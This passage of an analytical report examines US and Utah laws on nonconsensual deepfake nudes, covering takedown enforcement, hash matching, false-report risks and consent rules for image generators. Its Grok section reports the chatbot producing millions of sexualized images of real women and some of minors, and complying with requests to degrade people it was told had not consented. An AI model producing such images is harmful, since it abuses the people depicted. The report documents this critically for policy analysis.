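In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Reddit, Discord and the dating-app companies Bumble and Match Group. On 19 May the FTC (2026) announced that enforcement had started and opened its complaint website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov. In a blog post, the FTC (2026) also told platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance.

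A day later the FTC sent warning letters to 12 websites that offer nudify tools (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites*, 2026). The agency did not name them. In its template letter (FTC, 2026), it tells each recipient that staff have reason to believe the site is a covered platform and has failed to comply, and asks the operator to contact it within 48 hours with a plan. The letter mentions possible penalties but makes no formal finding of a violation.

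The violation named in the letters is the lack of any way to request removal. This was a sensible place to start, because an investigator can check for a reporting form without finding a victim or waiting 48 hours. But the takedown duty applies to pictures "published on the covered platform", and a nudify site that sends each fake privately to the customer who ordered it may have nothing on public display. The woman in the picture may also never learn that the site made it. A reporting form is more useful against sites that keep public galleries.

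In June, Orrick described enforcement as in full swing, which seems overstated for platforms. The FTC had sent letters and opened a website, and in September it was still encouraging complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). By early December, no FTC lawsuit or settlement under the takedown section had become public, nor had any count of the complaints. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that the agency is not pursuing anyone, because investigations are often confidential and can easily take longer than six months.

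In October, the FTC (2026) sued the operator of a service for victims of sextortion, meaning blackmail with sexual images, accusing the operator of misleading customers into believing that it would identify the blackmailers and end the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the operator's activities. The lawsuit is an ordinary deception claim, not a takedown case under the 48-hour rule.

Prosecutors have more results to show, partly because they had a year's head start. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) notes that the criminal part of the federal Take It Down Act took effect when the president signed it on 19 May 2025. It applies to people who knowingly publish intimate images online. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person depicted did not consent to its publication and that the publisher intended or caused harm. What the fake depicts must not be a matter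 of public concern or something the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. A takedown request doesn't have to establish harm or rule out public concern, so a platform may have to remove a picture even if posting it was not a federal crime.

Publishing a fake of an adult carries a maximum prison sentence of two years. The maximum is three years for a fake of a minor, and prosecutors must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Threatening to publish a fake carries up to 18 months if it depicts an adult and up to 30 months if it depicts a minor. Courts must also order restitution to victims of the publication offenses.

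The first person convicted was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026. *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, describes how he harassed at least six women from December 2024 to June 2025. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based AI models on his phone. He made a pornographic video that appeared to show one woman with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos. By mid-June 2026, according to Orrick, federal prosecutors in the Eastern District of New York had announced the arrests of two people for violating the act.

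A federal court sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison on 8 September 2026, Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The sentence is weak evidence of what the new offense adds, because it also covered cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. Those crimes must account for most of the 15 years, given the Take It Down Act's low maximums. Congress also can't punish conduct from before a law exists, so only the last few weeks of his campaign could have violated the act.

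## Whether takedown works in practice

Before May 2026, platforms in the United States had almost no legal reason to remove a fake nude, but a strong one to remove a pirated film quickly. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 federal law, shields a platform from damages for its users' piracy if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material after a valid complaint. In 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan used this difference to test whether legal pressure changes what a platform does.

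### The 2024 audit of X

For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to make one realistic nude picture of each of five invented women. They checked the faces with facial recognition software and reverse image searches to make sure none resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, for 50 posts in total. Posing as the women, they reported the posts from five accounts under X's policy against nonconsensual nudity and the posts from the other five as copyright infringement. They filed a separate report for each post and watched the posts for 21 days.

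X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours (20.3 hours on average) but none of the 25 in the nudity group. It also temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group and took no action against those in the nudity group.

X seemed to handle reports in batches and removed all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals are closer to five decisions. Even then, five out of five removed in one group and none out of five in the other would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

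It is harder to show that the law caused the difference, because the two reporting forms also differed. The nudity form required official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have. But X never replied to the nudity reports, whereas it had asked for more information when the researchers submitted a short copyright notice in a pretest. Low view counts don't explain the gap either, since posts in both groups averaged fewer than ten views. X may have had a competent copyright department and a neglected one for nudity, but companies staff copyright departments largely because of the law, so that would be one way legal pressure works.

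The study's lead author, Li Qiwei, draws the same lesson in Hindi (2026), *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*: "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." This seems right for X in 2024, but the Take It Down Act may not put as much pressure on platforms as copyright law does. A copyright owner can sue a platform directly and, if the work is registered, claim statutory damages, whereas only the FTC can enforce the federal takedown rule. HB 276 is closer to copyright law because it lets victims of fake nudes sue, but it doesn't provide statutory damages.

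Most people shown in deepfakes can't simply use the copyright form instead. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, and even a woman who took the selfie put through a nudify app does not clearly own the resulting fake. X also forwards copyright complaints, including the complainant's name and street address, to the person who posted the picture, so a woman reporting a stalker may well decide not to file one.

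### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Interviews suggest that X was not unusual. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victims of intimate image abuse for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*. The victims found platforms' reporting systems hostile and opaque, and rarely got meaningful action. The sample is too small to show how often reports fail, but some companies publish figures.

| Company and type of report | Period | Reports | Acted on | Share |
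|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, intimate images | 2025 | 1,086 | 723 | 67% |
| Cloudflare, intimate images | Second half of 2024 | 67 | 25 | 37% |
| Cloudflare, intimate images | First half of 2025 | 49 | 15 | 31% |
| Cloudflare, copyright | First half of 2025 | 124,872 | 54,357 | 44% |

The first row comes from Microsoft's *Digital Safety Content Report*, which covers the Bing search engine and services such as OneDrive and Xbox. The other rows come from the *Transparency Report* of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and cover websites it hosts. A report that a company didn't act on may have been incomplete or invalid, or may have concerned a picture that was already gone, so the shares aren't success rates. The figures provide a baseline from before the 48-hour rule, but they don't separate fakes from real photographs or give the time to removal.

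Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes three checks of 16 apps and platforms between 12 May and the federal deadline of 19 May 2026. The checks found some way to report a fake nude at every one except Apple's App Store. X, which had ignored the Michigan reports, now had an option labeled with the name of the act. For five of the 16, Indicator found no form for people without an account, though two of the five promised one from 19 May. Bluesky's form required logging in, even though the FTC's position is that victims don't need an account.

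Indicator checked the forms but did not test whether anyone acted on requests sent through them. Victims also have to find the form. A review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that ads for paid removal services can push the official pages down the search results.

Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, went through the reporting process at seven large platforms between February and May 2026. They found different definitions of a nonconsensual image on different sites, and no platform that defined consent. X's policy still referred to pictures "taken" without consent, which is an odd description of an image that nobody took. The paper also points out a nasty side effect of looking for one's own fakes. Searching for them can register as interest in them, and so raise them in search results and recommendations. (Crockett has consulted for StopNCII.org and the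 Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, two organizations that help victims, so the paper's sympathies are no surprise.)

Even if a platform removes every reported picture within two days, the victim still does most of the work. She has to search for the fakes, document them, report them, check whether they were removed and start again on the next website. She will never see some copies because, as Indicator notes, many circulate in private groups and disappearing messages. Others are on sites whose owners have no intention of complying. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) offers little hope of shutting down the trade as a whole.

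### How a platform finds copies

In a test before the main audit, the Michigan researchers found that a copyright report about one post did not lead X to remove the same picture elsewhere, even when one account had posted both copies. Federal law and HB 276 now require reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A large platform can't do that manually, so it uses hashes, which are short codes that software computes from a file.

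An exact hash, such as one made with SHA-256, depends on every bit of the file. Searching for exact hashes is fast, and a match is almost never wrong because two different files are extremely unlikely to share a hash. But the search misses any copy that has changed at all, since changing a single pixel or saving the picture again at a slightly lower quality produces a completely different hash.

A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks. Facebook developed one called PDQ and released it for others to use. In rough outline, the software shrinks the picture and discards its color. It then calculates 256 numbers that describe the broad pattern of light and dark, and finds their median. Each number above the median becomes a 1 and each of the others a 0, which gives a 256-bit code. Resizing or recompressing the picture changes the fine detail much more than the broad pattern, so most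 of the bits stay the same.

To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their codes differ. The recommended threshold for a match is 31 differing bits or fewer, about 12% of the total, according to the documentation for a version of PDQ on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages. Here is the same comparison with made-up 32-bit codes, for which 12% allows three differences.

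| Picture | Code | Bits that differ | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported fake | 1011 0010 1110 0100 0101 1001 0011 1010 | – | – |
| Resized copy | 1011 0110 1110 0100 0101 1000 0011 1010 | 2 | Yes |
| New fake of the same woman | 0010 1011 0100 1101 1100 0011 1001 0110 | 16 | No |

The resized copy differs in two bits, one in the second group and one in the sixth. The new fake differs in half of all the bits, about as many as expected for two unrelated pictures.

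By the same arithmetic, false matches should be rare. If each of PDQ's 256 bits were a coin toss, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 of them, and the chance of their differing in 31 or fewer would be far below one in a trillion trillion. The bits from real pictures are less random. A nearly blank image, for example, has too little pattern to give a reliable code, so the PDQ documentation recommends discarding codes with a low quality score.

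Missed copies are the bigger problem. A heavy crop, a rotation or a mirror image rearranges the broad pattern and can push a copy over the threshold. Li and colleagues call hash matching only a partial solution because people can edit a picture and upload it again. A platform can raise the threshold to catch more of these copies, but it will also flag more innocent pictures. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* arranges image comparison techniques from exact hashes, which are strict and need little computing power, through perceptual hashes to machine learning, which catches more altered copies but needs much more computing power.

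### When is a copy "identical"?

Neither law specifies which kind of comparison a platform must make. A platform that reads "identical" literally could search only for exact copies of the file. That search would miss many of the copies that victims most need removed, because reposting a fake from a screenshot creates a new file, and websites that compress uploaded pictures often create one too. A court would have good reason to reject the literal reading, since a recompressed picture looks like the same picture to a person viewing it.

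A platform has a stronger argument that a copy is not identical when the changes are larger. Utah's January bill would have required platforms to block "substantially similar" images, but legislators replaced those words with the federal rule on identical copies. A court would probably treat a resized or re-encoded file as identical, but not a copy with a third of the picture cropped out. It could rule either way on a light crop that removes only a watermark.

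A victim can still report the cropped version separately if what remains is intimate and identifies her, but the platform has no duty to look for it.

Much may depend on how a court or the FTC interprets "reasonable efforts". A platform that runs PDQ at the recommended threshold and misses a mirrored copy can argue that its efforts were reasonable. A platform that checked only exact hashes would have more trouble arguing this, since perceptual hashing software is free. Until a court or the FTC decides, companies have what Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* calls "wide latitude as to what counts as compliance".

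### StopNCII and the problem of new fakes

A takedown report covers only one platform, but StopNCII.org can alert many at once. The British nonprofit SWGfL runs the service for adults. According to *How StopNCII.org Works*, the software computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the picture on the user's phone or computer, and the picture never leaves the device.

The Free Speech Coalition's *Integrating StopNCII.org Into Your Platform*, a guide from an adult-industry trade group, describes the system as blocking matching uploads. SWGfL explains more carefully that a match goes to the company's moderators, who decide under the company's own policy, so listing a hash prompts a review but doesn't guarantee that the image will be blocked.

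The list protected more than 2 million images by late 2025, according to the Free Speech Coalition. Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit and X take part, and Google has agreed to join. Microsoft uses the list in Bing's image search, and Data Phoenix's *Microsoft will partner with StopNCII* reported that it had acted on 268,899 images there by August 2024. Microsoft received only 1,086 removal requests in all of 2025. The two figures cover different periods and count different things, but they suggest that platforms can find far more copies with a shared list than victims could report one at a time.

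Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* points out that a victim needs a copy of the picture to make a hash of it. She may already have a copy of a leaked selfie, but she has to find a fake and save it to her own device. That is unpleasant, and she can't do it if she has only heard about the picture from friends.

The worse limitation is that the list identifies particular pictures, so it can't block new fakes of the same person. Removing a fake may take two days, but the man who made it can put the same source photograph through a nudify app again and have another in minutes. The new picture may show the same face on a body in a different pose, with different lighting and a different background. Its pattern of light and dark is new, as in the last row of the table above, so it matches nothing on any list. Harlan and colleagues warn that perpetrators can quickly make new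 fakes once they realize that a victim is trying to get the pictures removed.

Facial recognition could in principle find new fakes of a known person, but it would also flag real photographs of that person, and the platform would have to scan the faces of everyone pictured on it. Neither law requires this. It would be better to stop new fakes at the services that generate them, which HB 276 regulates separately.

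### False reports and over-removal

Under the DMCA, a user who thinks a platform wrongly removed a post can send a counter-notice. The platform then restores the material within about two weeks unless the person who complained goes to court. Someone who knowingly makes a false copyright claim can be liable for damages. HB 276 borrows its takedown procedure from the Take It Down Act, which has no counter-notice process and no specific penalty for false reports.

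Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned Congress that people would use the act to remove lawful material. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims of intimate image abuse, also objected. Harlan and colleagues report that the group called the act "highly susceptible to abuse" because it lacks safeguards against false complaints.

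Suppose an adult performer posts a nude photograph of herself, and a former boyfriend reports it in her name, providing the required signature and statement of good faith. The moderator has no easy way to check the report, and the act protects good-faith removals, so deleting the photograph is the safer choice. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that all the incentives point toward "just remove it, remove it, remove it". She is particularly worried about sex workers, trans people and political speech that the Trump administration dislikes.

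The fear of political misuse comes from President Trump's 2025 speech to Congress, in which he said he would use the federal Take It Down Act for himself too, because nobody got treated worse online. Ordinary criticism of a president is not an intimate image, so a platform can reject a request to remove it. The danger is that platforms will remove it anyway, because they don't read reports properly or would rather not argue with the administration.

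The Michigan audit gives the critics some unintended support. Those 25 copyright complaints used invented identities and random street addresses, yet X removed every picture and suspended five accounts in about a day. It required a complete form but evidently did not verify who had filled it in. False reports of fake nudes may work too.

X did this under a law that has both a counter-notice and a remedy for false claims, so neither prevents wrongful removals. A counter-notice can only reverse them, and few people seem to file one. Cloudflare acted on 54,357 copyright reports about hosted content in the first half of 2025 and recorded four counter-notices and appeals. Nearly all the reports may have been justified, but a counter-notice also requires the user's name and address, which go to the complainant. The performer in the example may not want to send hers to a former boyfriend. Adding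 the DMCA's procedure to the Take It Down Act would probably help less than the Act's critics hope.

An appeal to the platform itself would be easier to use, and Microsoft's figures on child sexual abuse material suggest how much appeals can correct. Microsoft finds this material almost entirely with automated tools. In 2025 it acted against 22,651 accounts on its hosted services and reinstated 15% of them, about 3,400, after appeals. The comparison is loose, because suspending an account is more drastic than deleting a picture and the reinstatements may reflect many kinds of mistake.

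Supporters of fast removal answer that wrongly leaving a fake nude online is worse than wrongly deleting a lawful picture. A platform can restore a deleted picture, but if a fake nude stays up for a week, people will have seen and saved it, and nothing reverses that. Harlan and colleagues therefore want platforms to remove a picture as soon as the person depicted attests that she did not consent, and to check afterward. They also want a strong appeal process, and regret that the federal act doesn't require one.

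The case for taking a disputed picture down during an appeal is persuasive for most private individuals. It is weaker for a performer who loses income while her picture is down, and for an image that is newsworthy only for a week. Both sides want appeals, which platforms can offer without waiting for Congress, so the remaining disagreement is over whether the picture should stay up in the meantime.

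Soon after the deadline, victims' advocates raised the opposite concern, telling Axios that too many posts might stay online and that platforms disclosed too little about how they decide (*What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law*, 2026). Both fears could be justified, since the same platform can delete a performer's lawful photograph and ignore a genuine victim.

Platforms hold the data that would settle much of this, but the act doesn't require them to publish it. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, published on the day of the deadline, lists what they should disclose, including how many notices they received, what share they rejected, how long removal took and how many pictures they later restored. The essay suggests that it is reasonable to expect the first figures by the end of 2026. Microsoft's will be useful because it already has a baseline. If the share of requests it acts on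 rises from 67% to nearly 100% and it restores almost no pictures, the critics' prediction will look much stronger.

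## What AI image services must do

Part 2 of the Digital Voyeurism Prevention Act regulates the services that generate images, so it applies earlier than a takedown rule, which helps only after someone has posted a fake and the person in it has found it. Section 13-72b-201 forbids a generation service to distribute a counterfeit intimate image without first getting the consent of the person depicted. The ban applies regardless of what the service knew. If its software delivers a realistic nude of someone who hasn't consented, the service has broken the rule even if no employee saw the image, and it needs a safe harbor to escape liability.

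### Which services the ban covers

The Utah Legislature defined a generation service as one that enables users to generate intimate images, processes their requests on computers the operator controls "rather than solely on the user's local device", and distributes the results to users. Generating includes creating a picture with AI, materially editing one, or facilitating its creation.

| Service | Lets users make intimate images of real people | Uses the operator's computers | Delivers the result | Under the ban? |
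|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify website | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General chatbot that will make nudes from photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image service that blocks nudity | Not while the block works | Yes | Not while the block works | Arguable once a fake gets through |
| Model running on the user's own computer | Yes | No | No | No |

A nudify site might send each photograph to another company's AI model instead of using its own. Its operator could then argue that it doesn't control the computers that generate the image. That defense looks weak, because the site's own servers receive the request and return the picture, and the definition distinguishes the operator's computers only from the user's device. The company behind the model may also be a generation service, although it would probably argue that its only user is the site.

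The ban applies to a general chatbot if it will make nude images of a real person on request, even if nearly all of its users want things like recipes and birthday cards. The federal definition that Utah borrows concerns identifiable people, so a chatbot that draws nudes only of invented adults falls outside it, as long as none of them resembles a real person.

The ban doesn't apply to a model that runs entirely on the user's own computer, or to the developer who published that model for download. Lawmakers may have left this gap because no company receives the request, so none can check for consent. The word "solely" keeps the gap fairly narrow, since the ban still covers an app that looks local but sends the photograph to a server.

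### Why handing over one picture counts as distribution

HB 276 defines "distribute" more broadly than ordinary speech does. The definition covers providing, giving or transferring a fake, with or without payment, and expressly includes generating one and then providing it to the user. Without that wording, a nudify service could argue that it only made the picture and that the customer did any distributing. Some customers never post their pictures, and the takedown rules don't cover those.

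Section 201 also lets a service check finished pictures instead of refusing requests. It counts generating a fake as distribution only when combined with "the subsequent provision" of the fake, so a service hasn't distributed a nude if separate software detects and deletes it before the user sees anything.

### Whose consent, and to what?

The service must get consent from the person depicted before it generates the image, and it must confirm that person's identity "with reasonable accuracy". The consent must be express, voluntary and specific to that image, and the person must know the image's nature and purpose. The person must also remain able to revoke consent.

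Specific consent is hard to get before an image is made, because an image generator usually returns a different picture each time. The person depicted can instead approve a description, or a source photograph together with the requested change. A court will presumably accept that, because otherwise no one could ever consent. A blanket permission, such as an adult performer's license for any picture of her over the next year, looks insufficient. If the user wants a second version in another pose, the service should ask for consent again.

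The service also has to know whom to ask. A list of famous names and faces would help only a little. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) found public figures in only 6% of 20,000 images made by xAI's chatbot Grok. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports that nudified images on the forum 4chan have shifted from celebrities toward everyone else. To identify those people, a service would need a face database of nearly the whole population, which many victims would find alarming in itself.

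A service can check consent without having to identify a stranger. It can refuse every sexual edit of a photograph until the person in it comes forward, then compare the face in the photograph with a live picture of whoever is consenting. This avoids searching through millions of faces, and it fits section 201's rule that a service may not demand more personal information than it reasonably needs. Look-alikes and forgeries will occasionally defeat the comparison, but the "reasonable accuracy" standard seems to allow for that.

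Asking the user whether the person agreed would not be enough. Bouchaud found that when people called on Grok in a reply on X, 97.5% of the time they were replying to somebody else's post. (That figure includes ordinary questions as well as picture requests, and the author of a post isn't always the person pictured, so it is only a hint.)

When a service makes a picture from a text description alone, the invented face may resemble a real woman by accident. She is identifiable under Utah's definition if people can recognize her, whatever the user intended. The service could respond that a chance resemblance is not a depiction of her, and it would probably have the better argument if the user had never heard of her.

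The seven-year minimum for keeping records is shorter than the time a victim has to sue. Suppose a service delivers a picture on 1 March 2027 with valid consent and deletes the record on 1 March 2034. The woman in the picture can still sue until at least 1 March 2037, and by then the service may have no proof that she agreed. A careful company will keep its records for ten years or longer, but it will then hold a list of verified people who agreed to sexual pictures of themselves, which would attract hackers and blackmailers.

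### When somebody changes her mind

HB 276 makes consent revocable "at any time" but doesn't specify what a service must do next. If a woman revokes consent before the service makes the picture, the service should cancel the request. If she revokes it a week after delivery, the delivery was still lawful when it happened, and the service can't retrieve a copy the user has saved.

The service may still hold a copy, however, because many image tools keep a gallery of past work. Under the law, "distribute" includes providing access, so if the user downloads the picture from the gallery again the next day, the woman could argue that this is a new distribution without her consent. Each distribution is a separate violation. A sensible service would therefore remove the picture from the user's gallery, disable any shared links and refuse to make further versions. It should keep the record of her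 original consent, since that is its defense for the first delivery.

None of these measures is easy to build, and a service can avoid them all by blocking sexual images of real people. The main practical effect of the consent rules may be to encourage such blocking, because a general chatbot's operator gains little from offering these images and would have to spend a good deal on checking identities for each one.

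### The two safe harbors

A service that allows some intimate images can avoid liability for a nonconsensual one if it demonstrates all of the following:

- it doesn't hold itself out as a place to create counterfeit intimate images
- it has a written policy against nonconsensual ones, with reasonable safeguards and a procedure for reports, and followed it in the case at hand
- it publishes the policy and a general description of the safeguards
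- it runs a consent system that meets section 201
- it acts promptly to prevent further distribution once someone notifies it

A service can still qualify if a user deceives it, for example by forging his ex-wife's consent, as long as the service didn't know, its consent system was operating as designed, it reasonably relied on the information the system provided, and it acted promptly once it discovered the violation.

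The first condition rightly denies protection to nudify sites, but it may also deny it to an honest site that lets adult performers make explicit pictures of themselves. Those pictures are "counterfeit" under Utah's definition, which doesn't depend on consent. The site breaks no rule as long as every consent is genuine. If someone forges consent, the site would have to argue that the provision on deception protects it even when it doesn't meet the other conditions, a reading the text allows but doesn't require.

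The second safe harbor is the March exemption for services whose reasonable safeguards "categorically prevent" intimate images. Such a service needs no consent system, but it still mustn't advertise fakes, and it must act promptly after notice and publish its policy. (Lawmakers excused it from having the policy described in one paragraph but not from publishing that same policy, a slip that it can get around by posting its own rule against nudity.)

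Section 205 separately requires every generation service to inform users that nonconsensual fakes are prohibited, give them a way to report violations, and publish its policy and a description of its safeguards. These duties have almost no force on their own, because the right to sue covers violations of section 201 and no state agency enforces this half of the law. A service's main reason to publish its policy is that the safe harbors require it.

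### A filter that fails once

Suppose an image editor has a filter that blocks nudity. In 2027, users make 100,000 attempts to undress someone in a photo, and the filter stops all but one. The woman in that picture sues, arguing that the safeguards did not "categorically prevent" the fake because they let it through.

On her reading the exemption would be nearly useless, because a service needs it only when somebody sues over a picture the service delivered, and that one failure would disqualify it. Lawmakers also excused services that block intimate images from proving that they followed their policy "with respect to the alleged violation", which suggests that lawmakers expected some violations. "Categorically" more plausibly describes the filter's rule, which is to block all intimate images without trying to sort them by consent.

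The service should win that case, but the same reasoning doesn't excuse a bad filter. If this filter had stopped 99% of the attempts, it would have let through 1,000 fakes, and a court could well find that the safeguards were not reasonable or did not meaningfully prevent the category. HB 276 sets no acceptable failure rate. Under the law, the court is to consider industry standards, whether the service regularly updates its safeguards, whether it has technical measures to detect fakes, and how it responds to users who try to get around the safeguards.

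The European Union's standard is easier to meet. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has required "adequate technical safeguards" against such material, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). A filter can be adequate even if it sometimes fails, so European providers don't have to argue that a word like "categorically" allows occasional failures.

### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

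The Utah Legislature was considering HB 276 within weeks of the largest known failure of these safeguards, which involved Grok. On X, which xAI owns, users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok's account to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. An earlier warning came in August 2025, when *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) covered reports that the "Spicy" setting of Grok's video tool produced explicit deepfakes of celebrities.

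In late December users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress women or put them in bikinis. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a *New York Times* investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok made more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes a separate estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit.

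| Estimate by | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% of images |
| *New York Times* (Conger and colleagues) | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH (Engadget) | 20,000, over 11 days from 29 December | Men, women or children in sexual positions, in revealing clothing including swimwear, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or 3 million |

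All three used AI models to classify the pictures, and the *Times* and AI Forensics checked some by hand. The totals differ partly because CCDH counted men and children and covered a longer period. With 20,000 randomly chosen images, sampling error on the 65% figure is under one percentage point. The error is proportionally larger for CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children, which is based on 101 pictures in the sample. Allowing for sampling error alone, the number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

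A bigger limitation is that nobody counted nonconsensual fakes separately. CCDH didn't look at the requests, so its 3 million images include people whom Grok invented from a text description. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin did examine requests, and The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters of about 500 posts sought nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. That sample is small, but it suggests that most of the images don't show invented people.

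On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation on the platform to paying users. This sharply reduced the number of images but, as Engadget noted, also made image creation a premium feature. The following week X said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. By 13–14 January the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

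X's new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics found that both could still produce depictions of full nudity and sexual acts, which were far more explicit than what Grok had been posting on X.

### How governments responded

Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to finish their work. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. The Philippines and Malaysia blocked Grok, then lifted the blocks after X announced its changes. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, and California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January.

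By early December neither European investigation had produced a decision. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that Ofcom narrowed its case in October to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. Ofcom had concluded in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that British law limits what the regulator can do about standalone chatbots. HB 276 doesn't have this weakness because its definition of a generation service applies whether or not the service belongs to a social network.

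In the EU, the case against X concerns its duty to assess and reduce the risks of its platform. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She doubts that Europe needed a new ban before it had enforced its existing rules. That criticism doesn't fully apply to Utah, because before HB 276 the state had no rule requiring AI services to prevent sexually explicit deepfakes.

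### Which of those pictures would Utah's law reach?

HB 276 won't apply to the images Grok generated in January 2026. If Grok generated the same images in January 2027, the law would cover only some of them, and fewer than the headlines suggest.

| Picture of a real person | Counterfeit intimate image? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bikini or underwear | No | It shows none of the listed body parts |
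| Transparent bikini, tape or plastic wrap | Uncertain | A court would have to decide whether a visible nipple is "uncovered" |
| Clothed or in a bikini, with what looks like semen on the body | Probably | The federal definition lists sexual fluids separately and doesn't require nudity |
| Fully nude or in a sex act | Yes, if realistic | It fits the central part of the definition |

Bikini pictures probably made up a large share of the Grok images, since Grok usually blocked requests for nudes but allowed revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. A woman shown in one of these pictures would have no claim under HB 276, even if thousands of strangers had seen it.

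A plaintiff has a better chance with the pictures that show fluids. CCDH's examples included a healthcare worker in uniform with white fluid between her spread legs, and Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini with white fluid on her head. xAI could argue that the fluid might be anything, but the user's request, which the company has on record, would often show what the user meant it to be.

It is unknown how many of the 3 million pictures fall into each row, because all three estimates group ordinary swimwear with much more explicit material. The law seems to fit Grok's private app and website better than the public posts that caused the outrage. Section 201 forbids xAI to give a user a realistic nude of a colleague through the app, even if nobody else ever sees it.

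xAI probably couldn't have used a safe harbor for nudes made in the app that January. A tool that produces full nudity doesn't categorically prevent it, so xAI would have needed a consent system. Tests that month suggest that consent had little effect on Grok's output.

### How well do image services refuse?

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes tests that nine Reuters reporters ran after X announced its restrictions. The reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. In mid-January Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. In late January Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests.

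ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request, which is good evidence that xAI could have done better. Under Utah's safe harbors, a court must also consider "widely accepted industry standards", and a plaintiff could offer the three refusals as evidence of those standards.

The reporters never asked for full nudity or explicit sex, so their tests don't show how often any of the four would have produced a picture that HB 276 covers. A few dozen refusals also don't show that a chatbot will refuse the next 10,000 times, and the companies have replaced or changed many of their models since January. Later in 2026, *WIRED* found that Grok still hosted sexual deepfakes of famous women, but researchers told the magazine that new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes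 of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

Grok also changed the scale of the problem. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Even by the lowest estimate, Grok posted more sexualized images than that on an average day in early January. The comparison is loose because the forum's videos were pornographic and most of Grok's pictures apparently were not. But a chatbot inside a social network reaches people who would never have looked for a specialist forum.

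Better filters on the big chatbots would still leave the dedicated nudify sites, whose operators have no reason to refuse requests. Early evidence from the EU suggests these sites are hard to remove. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the EU's new ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still available in the EU, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

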